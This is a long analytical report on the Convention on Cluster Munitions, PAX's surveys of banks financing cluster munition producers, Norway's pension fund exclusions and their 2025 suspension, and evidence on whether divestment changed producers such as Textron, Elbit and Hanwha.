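# Cluster munition divestment campaigns as a model for investor pressure on autonomous weapons and AI developers

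## The ban on cluster munitions and the question of financing

A cluster munition is a weapon that opens in the air and releases many small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the weapon for the states that have joined it. From the mid-2000s, campaigners and some public pension funds also tried to persuade banks, insurers and funds to stop financing the companies that made cluster munitions. The Dutch peace organisation PAX came to lead that effort. Some people now want investors to put the same kind of pressure on makers of autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) and on developers of dangerous AI.

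### The weapon and the treaty

Armies fire cluster munitions from artillery, rocket launchers and mortars, or drop them from aircraft. One weapon can scatter dozens or hundreds of submunitions over an area the size of a football stadium. Those that explode on impact kill or maim soldiers and civilians, but many do not explode. An older American artillery shell, the M483A1, holds 88 submunitions. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* puts the historic failure rate of these submunitions at 6 to 14 percent, so each shell leaves roughly five to twelve live ones on the ground, where they act like landmines until someone clears or touches them.

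Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and that civilians made up 87 percent of those whose status was known. According to Mines Action Canada (2026), attacks caused 946 of these casualties and leftover submunitions caused 117. Leftover bombs still kill people in Laos more than fifty years after they were dropped.

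Governments first tried to address cluster munitions through the Convention on Conventional Weapons, an older arms treaty whose members include the major military powers. Talks there produced no agreement in 2008 and collapsed in 2011. States that wanted a ban had meanwhile started their own negotiations, the Oslo Process, and the Cluster Munition Coalition, a global alliance of non-governmental organisations, campaigned alongside them. In Wellington in February 2008, these states welcomed plans for a treaty against cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", in the words of a United Nations conference document. Delegates in Dublin adopted the treaty on 30 May 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

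The Wellington wording left room for cluster munitions whose harm somebody might call acceptable. The Dublin negotiators closed that gap with a definition. Article 2 defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It excludes weapons that dispense flares, smoke, pyrotechnics or chaff, those meant only for air defence, and those that produce electrical or electronic effects. A fact sheet of the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) describes these as "exclusions" and not exceptions. The distinction matters in law because an excluded weapon is not a cluster munition, so the ban still covers every cluster munition.

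One further exclusion mattered more to arms makers. It covers weapons built to avoid both the wide-area effect and the duds, and Rheinmetall's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, the German arms manufacturer's copy of the treaty, gives its conditions in full. A weapon has to meet all five:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
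- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

### The case of the CBU-105

The CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, made by the American company Textron, seems at first sight to be what this exclusion was meant for. Its submunitions use sensors to find vehicles to hit, while older types scatter without detecting targets. They were also unusually reliable. Since 2009 US budget law has blocked exports of cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded, and in 2011 the Pentagon's export agency named the CBU-105 and the closely related CBU-97B as the only ones that met this standard. Between 2008 and 2015 the United States agreed to sell the CBU-105 to seven buyers, including India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia.

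The bomb still fell under the ban because it carries too many submunitions. The treaty exempts only weapons with fewer than ten, and the inventory table that the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor reproduces lists ten per bomb. Those ten are canisters that each release four smaller warheads with their own sensors, so counting individual warheads gives forty. Each warhead weighs a few kilograms, well below the 20-kilogram ceiling in the general definition. A weapon must meet all five conditions to be exempt, so the number of submunitions is enough to ban the bomb, whether or not its warheads meet the four-kilogram minimum and despite their sensors.

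A weapon with fewer than ten submunitions must also meet the other four conditions to fall outside the ban. The US Army has since approved the XM1208, an artillery shell of Israeli design that dispenses nine, but the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) warns that the American replacements may still count as cluster munitions.

American export law judges cluster munitions by how often their submunitions fail, while the Convention judges them by how they are built. The same bomb could therefore be the only type that American firms could lawfully export and also be prohibited in more than a hundred countries. The Convention's test has a practical advantage for investors because anyone with the weapon's specifications can apply it without trusting a manufacturer's or ministry's figures on duds.

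### Members and producers

As of September 2026 the Convention has 112 states parties and 12 signatories that have not ratified it. Lithuania left on 6 March 2025, the first country to do so. It had never used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, but its government argued that it needed every available means of defence because the region had become more dangerous. Vanuatu joined six months later, which brought the total back to 112.

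Members appear to comply with the ban, and Mines Action Canada reports no confirmed use, production or transfer by any state after joining. The problem is that none of the eighteen countries that still produce cluster munitions, or reserve the right to, is a party. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil, Türkiye and both Koreas never joined, and neither did the EU members Poland, Romania and Greece. The United States maintains that cluster munitions provide a vital military capability.

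The ban on production therefore binds governments that have no producers left, and it does not apply to a factory in South Korea or Texas. The question of financing arises because the companies that own such factories sell shares and bonds and take out loans, and some of the buyers and lenders are in member states.

### Whether investing counts as assisting

Investors who object to a company have a few tools. *Divestment* means selling its shares or bonds, or ending loans to it, because of what it does. *Exclusion* is a standing decision not to hold a named company, whether or not the fund has ever owned its stock. *Engagement* means staying invested and using dialogue and votes to change the company's conduct. A *product-based criterion* excludes companies for what they make, however well they otherwise behave. Irish law has combined these tools since 2008. A manager of public money who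 finds a cluster munition producer in the portfolio must either establish that the company intends to stop producing them or sell the holding.

Whether the treaty restricts financing depends on Article 1(1)(c). In the text published by the UK government, it obliges each party never to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to engage in a prohibited activity. Production is one of these activities, but the article does not mention financing.

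PAX holds that the clause covers investment. In its survey of the field, *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions*, Beenes and Uiterwaal (2018) call financing a producer a clear form of assisting production. They argue that a loan for general purposes can pay for anything, and that a loan tied to a harmless project frees other money for cluster munitions. They also know of no case in which anyone financed cluster munitions as a separate project. If so, a ban that covered only earmarked funds would apply to no one. This is a strong argument about what an effective ban would need, but weaker evidence of what governments agreed to in 2008.

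Germany, Japan and Sweden, by contrast, hold that the Convention does not prohibit investment in production. One argument for this narrow reading is that Article 1 lists the acts it forbids (use, development, production, stockpiling, transfer), and the drafters could have included financing. Another is that "assistance" suggests some contribution to the act itself, whereas a fund that buys existing shares on a stock exchange pays another investor and gives the company nothing directly.

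More practical objections came up when countries wrote their own laws. In Luxembourg, the banking and fund associations argued that a bank could never be completely sure a client had no link to cluster munitions, and the final law forbids only "knowingly" financing them. The Swiss act bans direct financing of prohibited weapons, but it bans buying a producer's shares or bonds only when the purchase is used to get around that ban. A 2014 motion sought to extend the act to all investment in producers. The government replied that this went beyond the aim of preventing circumvention, and the lower house of parliament rejected the motion in 2016.

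Governments seem to apply different meanings of "assist" to investment and to joint military operations. Article 21 allows members to take part in joint operations with states outside the treaty. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom treat investment as forbidden assistance, yet they hold that Article 21 can override the ban on assistance when they fight alongside an ally. Germany and Sweden take a strict view of joint operations and a lenient one of investment. Governments seem to have settled each question separately, probably with the drawbacks of each answer in mind.

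The members have never collectively settled whether the Convention already prohibits investing in producers. In their 2015 action plan, they said that states "may wish to consider" laws against such investment, and in the 2021 plan they encouraged these laws. These calls for legislation prove little either way. Those who think the Convention doesn't cover investment can fairly ask why members would encourage a rule that already binds them, but the Convention obliges members to put all of its prohibitions into national law anyway.

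PAX's 2018 edition counted 35 states that had declared investment prohibited and 11 with laws against it. The total of 46 was up from 38 a year earlier, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Precipitous drop in cluster munitions investments shows impact of global ban* (2018). The 2025 edition of the Monitor lists 38 statements and still 11 laws. No state appears on both lists, so 49 of the Convention's 124 members and signatories have taken a position against investment. After rising by eight in one year, the total rose by only three in almost seven years, with the addition of Chile, Ecuador and the Philippines. More than three dozen parties have given no view on investment or the treaty's other disputed points.

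### What the national laws forbid

Belgium legislated on financing first, in March 2007, before the Convention existed. The Dutch rule took effect in January 2013. Beenes and Uiterwaal set out both texts, which differ considerably.

| | Belgium | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Any person or company | Financial institutions operating in the Netherlands |
| What the law forbids | Loans, bank guarantees and own-account purchases of securities | Loans, transactions in securities, and private stakes |
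| Which companies it covers | Those that make or trade in submunitions, and their majority owners | Those that make, sell or distribute cluster munitions or essential parts, and their majority owners |
| Index funds | Exempt, with no ceiling | Exempt if producers make up less than 5% of the index |
| Funds run by third parties | No separate exemption | Exempt if producers make up less than 5% of the fund |
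| Specific projects | Exempt if the company declares in writing that the money serves other ends | Exempt if the money does not go to cluster munitions |
| Penalty | One month to five years in prison, a fine of €100 to €25,000, or both | A basic fine of €500,000, up to €1 million |

Both laws apply to the whole company, not just its bomb-making, as PAX wants, but their exemptions undo much of this. Cluster munition producers seldom make up close to 5 percent of an index, so the Dutch ceiling rarely has any effect, and an ordinary index fund can lawfully hold their shares in either country. The exemption for specific projects is open to PAX's objection that a company can move money internally once it has it. The Dutch rule also leaves out dual-use components, which have both civilian and military uses.

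Enforcement differs too. The Belgian law requires the government to publish a list of producers, and it defines financing by reference to that list. More than ten years after the law passed, the responsible minister had not published one. The Dutch law does not provide for a list, but the financial regulator worked with the industry to draw one up. That list is regularly updated, and the regulator investigates if an investment in a company on it is found.

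Several of the other nine laws are narrower. Ireland's covers only public money from the state's central fund, so it does not apply to private banks or even local authorities. New Zealand's applies to everyone and carries up to seven years in prison, but only if investors intend or know that their funds will go into developing or producing cluster munitions. A bank's general-purpose loan to a producer may therefore well be legal.

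## How producers were named and excluded: PAX and Norway's pension fund

Investors need to know which companies produce cluster munitions before they can exclude them. PAX publicly named the producers nine times between 2009 and 2018, along with the banks and funds financing them. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the state fund that invests the country's oil revenue, had already excluded its first producers in 2005, three years before the Convention.

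### How a company got onto PAX's list

PAX took its definition of the weapon from the Convention. It treated a company as a producer if the company or a subsidiary developed or made cluster munitions, submunitions or "key components", meaning parts essential to the weapon. The share of the company's turnover that came from these products did not matter. PAX listed the American company Orbital ATK because it built the rocket motor for Textron's Sensor Fuzed Weapon.

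Beenes and Uiterwaal explain in the 2018 edition that the researchers began with a long list of companies. The researchers added a company if they found evidence that it had made cluster munitions since 30 May 2008, when delegates in Dublin adopted the Convention, or had begun planning or developing them within the past year. A clear description of a contract or delivery in a trade journal was enough, as was a line in a recent government budget. Advertising at an arms fair within the past year also counted, unless other evidence contradicted it. A company could stay off the list by stating publicly that it would end its involvement within twelve months.

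PAX then kept only the companies for which it could find an investor, and called the result the red flag list. In 2018 it had seven names: Avibras of Brazil, Bharat Dynamics of India, China Aerospace Science and Industry (CASIC) and Norinco of China, and Hanwha, LIG Nex1 and Poongsan of South Korea. This second step removed most state-owned and privately held producers. For example, PAX had for years considered the Israeli company IMI Systems a producer, but the Israeli state owned it and PAX could find no outside financing. In 2018 Elbit Systems, which had outside investors, was about to buy IMI. IMI's weapons now mattered to Elbit's shareholders, and PAX published a warning naming six institutions that financed Elbit.

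The evidence against the seven companies varied in strength. South Korea's procurement agency had described LIG Nex1's new ship-launched missile as carrying hundreds of submunitions. An Avibras representative said in 2010 that cluster munitions brought in $60–70 million a year, but PAX did not know whether the company still made them in 2018. Poongsan wrote to PAX in 2016 that it had stopped making two of its cluster shells, but displayed a third at a fair in Bahrain the next year.

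In practice, PAX put the burden of proof on the company. Once there was evidence of production after May 2008, a company that stayed silent remained on the list. This seems fair given how little public information there is about the trade, but it also meant that a company's own declaration could strongly affect PAX's decision. PAX removed Textron and Orbital ATK in 2018 after both said they had stopped production. Textron still had contracts that year to maintain the weapon for the US Air Force and to support Indian flight tests. PAX regarded this work as assistance with stockpiling, which the Convention prohibits, but not as production.

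### Which investments counted

The Dutch research firm Profundo searched stock exchange filings, annual reports and financial databases for links to the listed companies. It counted loans, underwriting (helping a company sell new shares or bonds), and the holding or management of shares and bonds, including those held for clients. For the 2018 edition, it included loans and underwriting since 1 June 2015 and the latest holdings available up to 1 June 2018.

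PAX left out holdings below 1 percent, or below 0.1 percent for the Asian companies, where a few local shareholders own large stakes and foreign funds seldom reach 1 percent. It listed these smaller holdings on its website.

PAX put any institution with a link above these limits in its "Hall of Shame". It counted the full amount of the investment, however little of the company's business was in cluster munitions. The totals therefore measure investment in the producers, which is much larger than spending on the weapons. They also combine different kinds of investment. Of the $24 billion in the 2013 edition, $16 billion consisted of shares and bonds that institutions owned or managed, according to IKV Pax Christi's *Leading financial institutions invest in producers of banned cluster bombs* (2013), published under PAX's former name. Much of that money probably went to earlier shareholders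 rather than to the producers.

### Who got praised

The "Hall of Fame" was for institutions with a published policy that excluded every producer, covered all of a producer's activities and applied to every kind of financing. PAX also checked their portfolios without applying its own thresholds, because any holding was evidence that a policy wasn't working.

PAX listed institutions as "Runners-Up" if their public policy had gaps or if they broke a good one. The gaps were usually clients' money, funds run by outside managers, loans for civilian projects and index funds. Many institutions told PAX that they could not remove companies from an index fund. PAX replied that the Norwegian insurer Storebrand already did so. The same institution could be a Runner-Up for its policy and in the Hall of Shame for its investments.

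Norway's fund had been in PAX's Hall of Fame since the first edition, and PAX still considered its policy comprehensive in 2018. But PAX's researchers found that the fund held $4.4 million in LIG Nex1, which they had just added to their list of producers. PAX moved the fund to the Runners-Up until it was clear that the fund no longer had investments in any producer. The holding was tiny for a fund of that size, and the demotion reflects how strictly PAX applied its rule more than the quality of the fund's policy.

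The 2018 edition gives two figures for the number of institutions with policies, 104 and 110. The correct figure is 110, because the report profiles 48 institutions in the Hall of Fame and 62 as Runners-Up.

### The totals from 2009 to 2018

In October 2009, the first edition of the survey that Beenes and Uiterwaal later continued listed loans, underwriting and holdings totaling about $21.1 billion. Six months later the total was more than $43 billion, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Banks urged to stop funding cluster bomb producers* (2010). The value of shares and bonds had nearly tripled, while loans had fallen. Rising share prices and a better search probably explain much of the jump, since investors are unlikely to have tripled their holdings in half a year.

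The Cluster Munition Coalition (2011) announced a slightly lower sum for the third edition. The total was back at almost $43 billion in the fourth, according to *World's leading banks invest in cluster bomb producers* (2012) by FairFin, PAX's Belgian partner. It fell by $19 billion in 2013, and IKV Pax Christi attributed the whole fall to Lockheed Martin, which had ended its involvement in making cluster bomb components. The total rose again in the editions announced by the Cluster Munition Coalition (2014) and in the Coalition's *Over US$28 billion invested in companies that produce internationally banned cluster bombs* (2016). PAX did not publish an edition in 2015, and the 2018 edition was the last, according to the campaign's website, Stop Explosive Investments.

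| Edition | Institutions in the Hall of Shame | Total investment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | 138 | $21.1 billion |
| April 2010 | 146 | more than $43 billion |
| May 2011 | 166 | $39 billion |
| June 2012 | 137 | almost $43 billion |
| December 2013 | 139 | more than $24 billion |
| November 2014 | – | $27 billion |
| June 2016 | 158 | more than $28 billion |
| 2017 | 166 | $31 billion |
| December 2018 | 88 | $8.7 billion |

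The final decline may overstate the campaign's success. Beenes and Uiterwaal acknowledge that it is largely due to the removal of Textron and Orbital ATK, and their Appendix 2 suggests that the removal explains even more of it than they say. The appendix lists investors in those two companies, using the same dates and a 1 percent floor. It gives no total, but its rows add up to about $39.9 billion from 84 institutions, 16 of which are also in the Hall of Shame.

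If PAX had kept both companies on the list, the 2018 edition would have shown about $48.6 billion from 156 institutions, the highest sum in the series and only ten fewer institutions than in 2017. Removing the two companies therefore accounts for more than the entire fall in the reported sum. Northrop Grumman was buying Orbital ATK at the time, and funds that trade on takeovers may have inflated the $48.6 billion figure, but there is no sign that investors left in large numbers.

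PAX's count of departures points the same way. Of the 166 institutions in the 2017 Hall of Shame, 104 were gone a year later:

- 63 had been there because of Textron or Orbital ATK;
- 26 had made loans or done underwriting that was now too old to count;
- 15 had holdings in Asian companies that fell below the 0.1 percent floor.

Some institutions in the last two groups may have pulled back deliberately, but PAX doesn't attribute any of the 104 departures to a new policy. The pattern was similar in 2010, when 42 institutions left. According to that year's edition, only the Belgian bank KBC had definitely sold its shares because of a policy, and one Canadian pension investor had probably done so. Another 18 had sold some shares for ordinary trading reasons.

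Other figures in the reports are better evidence that investors changed. PAX found 27 institutions with a policy against cluster munitions in 2009 and 110 in 2018. Part of that growth must come from a wider search, since the first edition covered only policies available in English or Dutch. The number of investors from countries that had signed or joined the Convention fell from 45 in 2009 to 22 in 2013 and 7 in 2018. Adding back the investors in Textron and Orbital ATK raises the 2018 figure to 16, which makes the decline much less steep. Some of the drop since 2009 is also due to Lockheed Martin and L-3 Communications leaving the list.

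### How Norway's fund excluded companies

The Norwegian government adopted ethical guidelines for the fund in 2004. Their product-based criterion rules out companies that make weapons that "violate fundamental humanitarian principles through their normal use". The fund's Council on Ethics, an independent advisory body, concluded that cluster munitions met this description because they do not distinguish between military and civilian targets.

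The Council investigated companies and recommended exclusions. The finance ministry decided on them until 2015, when that power passed to Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund. The fund published the names of the excluded companies and the reasons. The Council reviewed the exclusions every year, and an exclusion could end once a company had stopped making the weapon.

Hanwha went through this procedure in 2007. It told the fund in writing that it made rockets with submunitions, and in May the Council recommended that the ministry exclude it. PAX was still using Hanwha's answer as evidence eleven years later.

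By then the fund had acted against much larger companies. In 2005 the ministry excluded Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics, Raytheon, Thales and L-3 Communications over cluster munitions. It excluded Hanwha at the end of 2007 and Textron at the end of 2008. Most of these decisions came before any treaty banned the weapon, so the ministry could not cite a breach of international law and had to base them on the fund's own guidelines.

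According to Beenes and Uiterwaal, as of July 2018 the fund excluded General Dynamics, Hanwha, Poongsan and Textron over cluster munitions. It no longer excluded Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Thales and L-3 on this ground. Lockheed Martin had stopped making cluster munition components, but the fund still refused to hold it because of its work on nuclear weapons, which the same guideline covers. A company therefore has less to gain from giving up one objectionable product if it still makes others.

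Norway's pension fund still excluded Textron in July 2018, about a year after the company's last delivery of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. Textron's maintenance contracts may have been a reason, or the fund's review may have lagged. PAX took Textron off its own list that December.

The fund and PAX disagreed about other companies too. General Dynamics was on the fund's list in 2018 but not on PAX's, while LIG Nex1 was on PAX's list and in the fund's portfolio. Other investors' lists differed even more. The Danish manager BankInvest excluded three companies over cluster munitions that year, two of them from the Poongsan group. The pension fund for Dutch general practitioners excluded 56, including Hanwha's life insurance company and an Indian telecoms firm. They used different research providers and differed on how much of a corporate group to exclude, so one fund could exclude a producer that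 another held, even when both had promised to avoid the same weapon.

### The suspension of 2025

Norway's parliament halted new ethical exclusions in November 2025. According to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*, it did so because members worried that the Council might call for excluding Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft over their services to the Israeli government. The fund held $103 billion of its $1.9 trillion in these three companies.

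The Norwegian Ministry of Finance later wrote to a United Nations working group that parliament had asked for a review of the ethical framework on 4 November. Parliament suspended the Council's work during the review. ICAN Norge, the Norwegian branch of the campaign against nuclear weapons, objects in its timeline *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that parliament skipped the usual committee stage. It adds that the interim guidelines did not allow the fund to exclude any company on ethical grounds.

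The dispute was about the conduct of technology companies, but the suspension also covered weapons. Earlier exclusions stayed in force. If the Council had found a new cluster munition producer in the portfolio during this period, the fund could not have excluded it under the ordinary procedure.

The government appointed a committee on 7 November 2025 and received its report on 15 October 2026, according to the committee's official page, Regjeringen's *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026). Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank, chaired the committee, and its report is titled *Responsible Financial Management* (NOU 2026: 11).

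### What the committee proposed

*Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), an article from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), where one of the nine members is a professor, describes the main proposals. The Council on Ethics would resume its work and keep its independence. It would assess whether there was a risk of serious ethical breaches but no longer recommend what to do about them. Norges Bank would choose the measure, as a general rule trying engagement first and excluding a company only if that failed.

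The committee would keep the ban on nuclear weapon producers but exempt companies based in nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and are allied with Norway, which in practice means the United States, the United Kingdom and France. Several American and European defence companies could then return to the fund. Lockheed Martin seems an obvious candidate, more than twenty years after its first exclusion.

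The exception does not extend to cluster munitions, so it would not help a company that makes both weapons. The preference for engagement could matter more. If Norges Bank applied that preference to cluster munition producers, the fund might keep their shares while it tried to persuade them to stop. This would weaken the main feature of a product-based criterion, which is that making the product is enough to exclude a company.

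Gjedrem's committee based its argument on the changed security situation and the importance of NATO's nuclear deterrent, and noted that the fund had become larger and more important to Norwegian welfare. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it "a paradox" that Norway depends on its allies' nuclear weapons but its fund cannot invest in the companies that make the deterrent credible (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026). Hans Andreas Limi of the right-wing Progress Party added that Norway itself buys defence equipment from companies the fund has to avoid.

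Critics mostly pointed to the danger of the weapons. Raymond Johansen, a veteran of Stoltenberg's own Labour Party, said that anyone who sees nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity has not understood the risk. Kirsti Bergstø, leader of the Socialist Left, called for disarmament and said suspending the Council had been a mistake. The Norwegian Red Cross called the proposal a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026).

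These objections do not really answer Stoltenberg's charge of inconsistency. A better reply might be that a country can rely on a weapon reluctantly without wanting to profit from its production. But the charge does not apply to the exclusion of cluster munition producers. Norway has given up cluster munitions by treaty, and while it remains a member, owning the companies that make them would be inconsistent.

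Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said on the day of publication that the report would go through a public hearing before the government formed an opinion and presented a proposal. Labour's minority government needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both parties oppose the nuclear exception.

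## Whether the pressure changed what producers did

Investors who avoid a company can raise its cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors, so that fewer of its projects are worth pursuing. They can also stigmatize it, which may leave fewer funds willing to own its shares, embarrass its managers or encourage governments to act, even if the share price barely moves.

### Why other investors buy the shares

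When a fund sells its shares in a bomb maker, the buyers want a slightly lower price for holding more of the company than before. That lower price means the company gets less for each share it next issues, so the effect on its cost of capital depends on how big a discount the buyers want.

Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, expect the discount to be tiny. Large portfolios of shunned and acceptable shares tend to rise and fall together, so investors without ethical objections readily swap one for the other. The new owners are also unlikely to press for change, since the people who sold were the ones who cared. In an earlier presentation of this work, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) approximate the extra return that shunned companies have to offer:

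extra return ≈ market risk premium × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

The market risk premium is the extra return investors expect from shares over a safe investment. V is the fraction of the stock market's value made up by the shunned companies, γ is the fraction of investors' wealth held by those who avoid them, and ρ is the correlation between the shunned companies' returns and those of other companies.

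For the United States, they used a premium of 6 percent and counted a company as shunned if the index provider FTSE left it out of its ethical index. Such companies made up 27 percent of the market, and their returns had a correlation of 0.93 with the rest. Ethical funds held 2 percent of mutual fund money. This gives:

6% × 0.27 × (0.02/0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%

Divestment would raise the return a company has to offer investors from, for example, 8 percent a year to about 8.0045 percent. Even if a third of investors avoided the targeted companies, the extra return would be only about 0.11 percent. Ethical investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of the market to have a significant effect.

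Cluster munition producers are a far smaller target, so the effect is smaller still. If they make up 0.1 percent of the market, a third of investors avoid them, their correlation with other shares is only 0.5, and they are twice as volatile as the market, the extra return is about 0.009 percent. The doubled volatility multiplies the result by four in the full formula. The effect is still small because the remaining investors need little extra return to take on so few shares.

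Berle, He and Ødegaard (2023), in *The expected returns of ESG excluded stocks*, object that buyers cannot easily tell why a share is cheap. The price may be low because ethical funds are selling or because somebody knows bad news about the company, so buyers may hold back and the discount may last. But the paper adds that a public exclusion could remove this doubt and prompt people to buy. If so, publicizing an exclusion helps to stigmatize a company but weakens the effect on its cost of capital.

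Refusing a loan, by contrast, withholds money the company would have received directly. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that this achieves much either, because other lenders will usually fund a profitable project. PAX's 2018 list seems to support their view for some producers, since 53 of its 88 investors came from China or South Korea, which are both outside the Convention.

### Share prices after Norway's exclusions

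In *Corporate Ethical Behaviours and Equity Value* (2017), Atta-Darkua measured how share prices changed when Norway's fund announced exclusions. She compared each company's returns with the returns predicted from regional market factors. The average company lost 1.10 percent, or about $65 million, from two days before the announcement to the day itself. The loss reached 1.75 percent by the fifth day but disappeared within two working weeks. Pension funds and endowments then owned less of the excluded companies, while index funds increased their holdings relative to other funds. One would expect this if investors who don't share the fund's objections buy what others sell.

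*The stock market and corporate consequences of ethical exclusions* (Berle, He and Ødegaard, 2025) looked at longer-term returns. The researchers built a portfolio of the 189 companies that the fund excluded between 2004 and 2021, adding each one the month after its exclusion. It earned about 5 percent a year more than a standard model predicted. The extra return disappeared for companies whose exclusion the fund later revoked.

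If investors demanded that extra 5 percent because of the exclusions, the cost of capital rose about a thousand times more than Berk and van Binsbergen estimate. Share prices should then have fallen sharply and stayed down, because a rise in the required return from 8 to 13 percent would cut the value of a share with a constant dividend by more than a third. Berle and colleagues found no lasting fall, and concluded that even a fund of this size cannot achieve much on its own. Other investors may already have been avoiding the same companies, or the companies may have done better than expected. Only 26 of the exclusions concerned weapons of any kind, compared with 75 for coal, so the result is weak evidence about cluster munitions in particular.

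Few companies changed enough to return to the fund, which revoked 26 of the 189 exclusions (14 percent). Companies with fast-growing revenue were more likely to return, perhaps because they needed to raise money. In four cases the company had sold the subsidiary responsible, which can satisfy an investor without stopping production.

### Why Textron stopped

Textron is the best-documented case. Abramson and Jensen (2016), in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, in her *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event*, describe most of the events that led up to its decision:

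- **2007:** The United States budgeted money for new cluster munitions for the last time. Textron then depended on foreign orders for its Sensor Fuzed Weapon.
- **From March 2015:** A Saudi-led coalition bombed Yemen. Researchers found Textron's weapon there, including submunitions that had failed to disperse or explode.
- **Early 2016:** Activists demonstrated outside Textron's headquarters in Providence, Rhode Island, with a petition that more than 3,000 people had signed. In April, police arrested three who had chained themselves to the front doors.
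- **27 May 2016:** *Foreign Policy* reported that the Obama administration had suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia.
- **16 June 2016:** The House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against writing the suspension into law.
- **30 August 2016:** Textron announced in a stock-exchange filing that it would stop production. It cited "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting government approval for sales in the "current political environment".

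The filing is good evidence that orders and export approvals mattered, since a company risks legal trouble if it misleads its shareholders. The filing need not list every reason, and few managers would volunteer that pressure from campaigners had influenced them. But the reasons it gives are enough to explain the decision, since Textron had no American customer and could no longer count on selling to foreign ones.

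Stopping also cost Textron little. According to Defense Daily (2016), the company expected restructuring charges of $110–140 million, partly for an unrelated reorganisation. It was hardly short of capital, with sales of $6.7 billion in the first half of that year and profit up 11 percent.

The main evidence for investor pressure is an analyst's note from the day after Textron's announcement. *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*, published by Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign site about investment in nuclear weapons, quotes the note at length. The analyst wrote that the weapon had limited the "ownability" of Textron's shares among foreign funds, and that dropping it could open the shares to "most of Europe".

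The analyst took the exclusions seriously and saw a benefit in ending them, but this does not show that Textron's managers agreed or that the exclusions had lowered the share price. The analyst presented the wider pool of investors as a hidden advantage of a decision Textron had already made.

The timing also supports the commercial explanation. Textron kept making the weapon for more than seven years after Norway's fund excluded it, but gave it up three months after the Saudi suspension. Investors may have made a product with shrinking sales less attractive to keep, but Textron would probably have stopped without their pressure once orders ran out.

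Campaigners have a stronger claim to have influenced the government. US export law limited duds to 1 percent and required buyers to use cluster munitions away from civilians. The researchers in Yemen found evidence that Textron's weapon exceeded the dud limit and was used near civilians. Their work may well have helped create the "political environment" that Textron complained about, but this pressure came through export policy, not finance.

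### Other companies that stopped

The evidence of investor influence is more direct for Singapore Technologies Engineering, which announced in November 2015 that it no longer designed, made or sold cluster munitions, although Singapore had not joined the Convention. Its president said that investors had repeatedly asked about its position on weapons banned by international law, according to Human Rights Watch (2016). The company thus linked its decision to investors, which Textron never did. The president did not mention a higher cost of capital.

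Orbital ATK's exit adds little to the case that investor pressure changed what producers did, because the company lost the customer for its rocket motors when Textron stopped making cluster bombs. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* reports that Orbital ATK made its last delivery in 2016 and told a number of investors about its decision, so the company clearly thought they would want to know.

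Northrop Grumman bought Orbital ATK in 2018 and inherited a contract to test ageing American cluster bombs. It announced in January 2021 that it would give up this work. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions* quotes Northrop's chief executive, Kathy Warden, on the need to be "thoughtful about potential human rights implications". The US Air Force still had bombs to test, so a lack of demand does not explain this decision as easily as it explains Textron's. Reputation seems a likely motive, and PAX had urged shareholders to raise the matter with the company. But ending a testing contract did not stop anyone from making cluster munitions.

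Investor pressure appears to have changed what the Israeli company Elbit did, but it did not stop the M999 cluster shell. After buying IMI Systems in 2018, Elbit would not tell PAX whether it planned to end IMI's cluster munition production. According to The Intercept (2026), Elbit later dropped the M999 after a backlash from investors. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making cluster munitions (The National, *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026). But the state-owned company Tomer took up the M999, and the US Army adopted it as the XM1208.

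### Companies that carried on

Stigma may affect how companies advertise cluster munitions before it affects production. Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate, became more discreet about the weapons long before there was any sign that it had stopped making them. Beenes and Uiterwaal found that Hanwha made 42,800 submunitions for artillery shells in 2011. By March 2012 it had removed two cluster munition products from its website, but its catalogue at an Abu Dhabi arms fair in 2013 still included one of them. In February 2017 it applied for a patent on a self-destructing fuze for submunitions. The Brazilian company Avibras also removed submunition warheads from its website without announcing that it had stopped making them.

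South Korea has not given up cluster munitions, whether Hanwha's production lines have since closed or gone to another owner. The 2026 edition of the Cluster Munition Monitor found evidence of new production there. Selling the lines to another company would improve Hanwha's standing with investors but would not reduce the number of submunitions.

| Company | Investors | Known demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
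| Textron | American and foreign funds | Foreign orders only after 2007 | Last delivery in 2017 |
| Elbit | Outside shareholders | US Army later adopted the M999 | Dropped the M999, which Tomer took up |
| Hanwha | A few large local shareholders, small foreign stakes | South Korean government, some exports | Developing submunition parts in 2017 |
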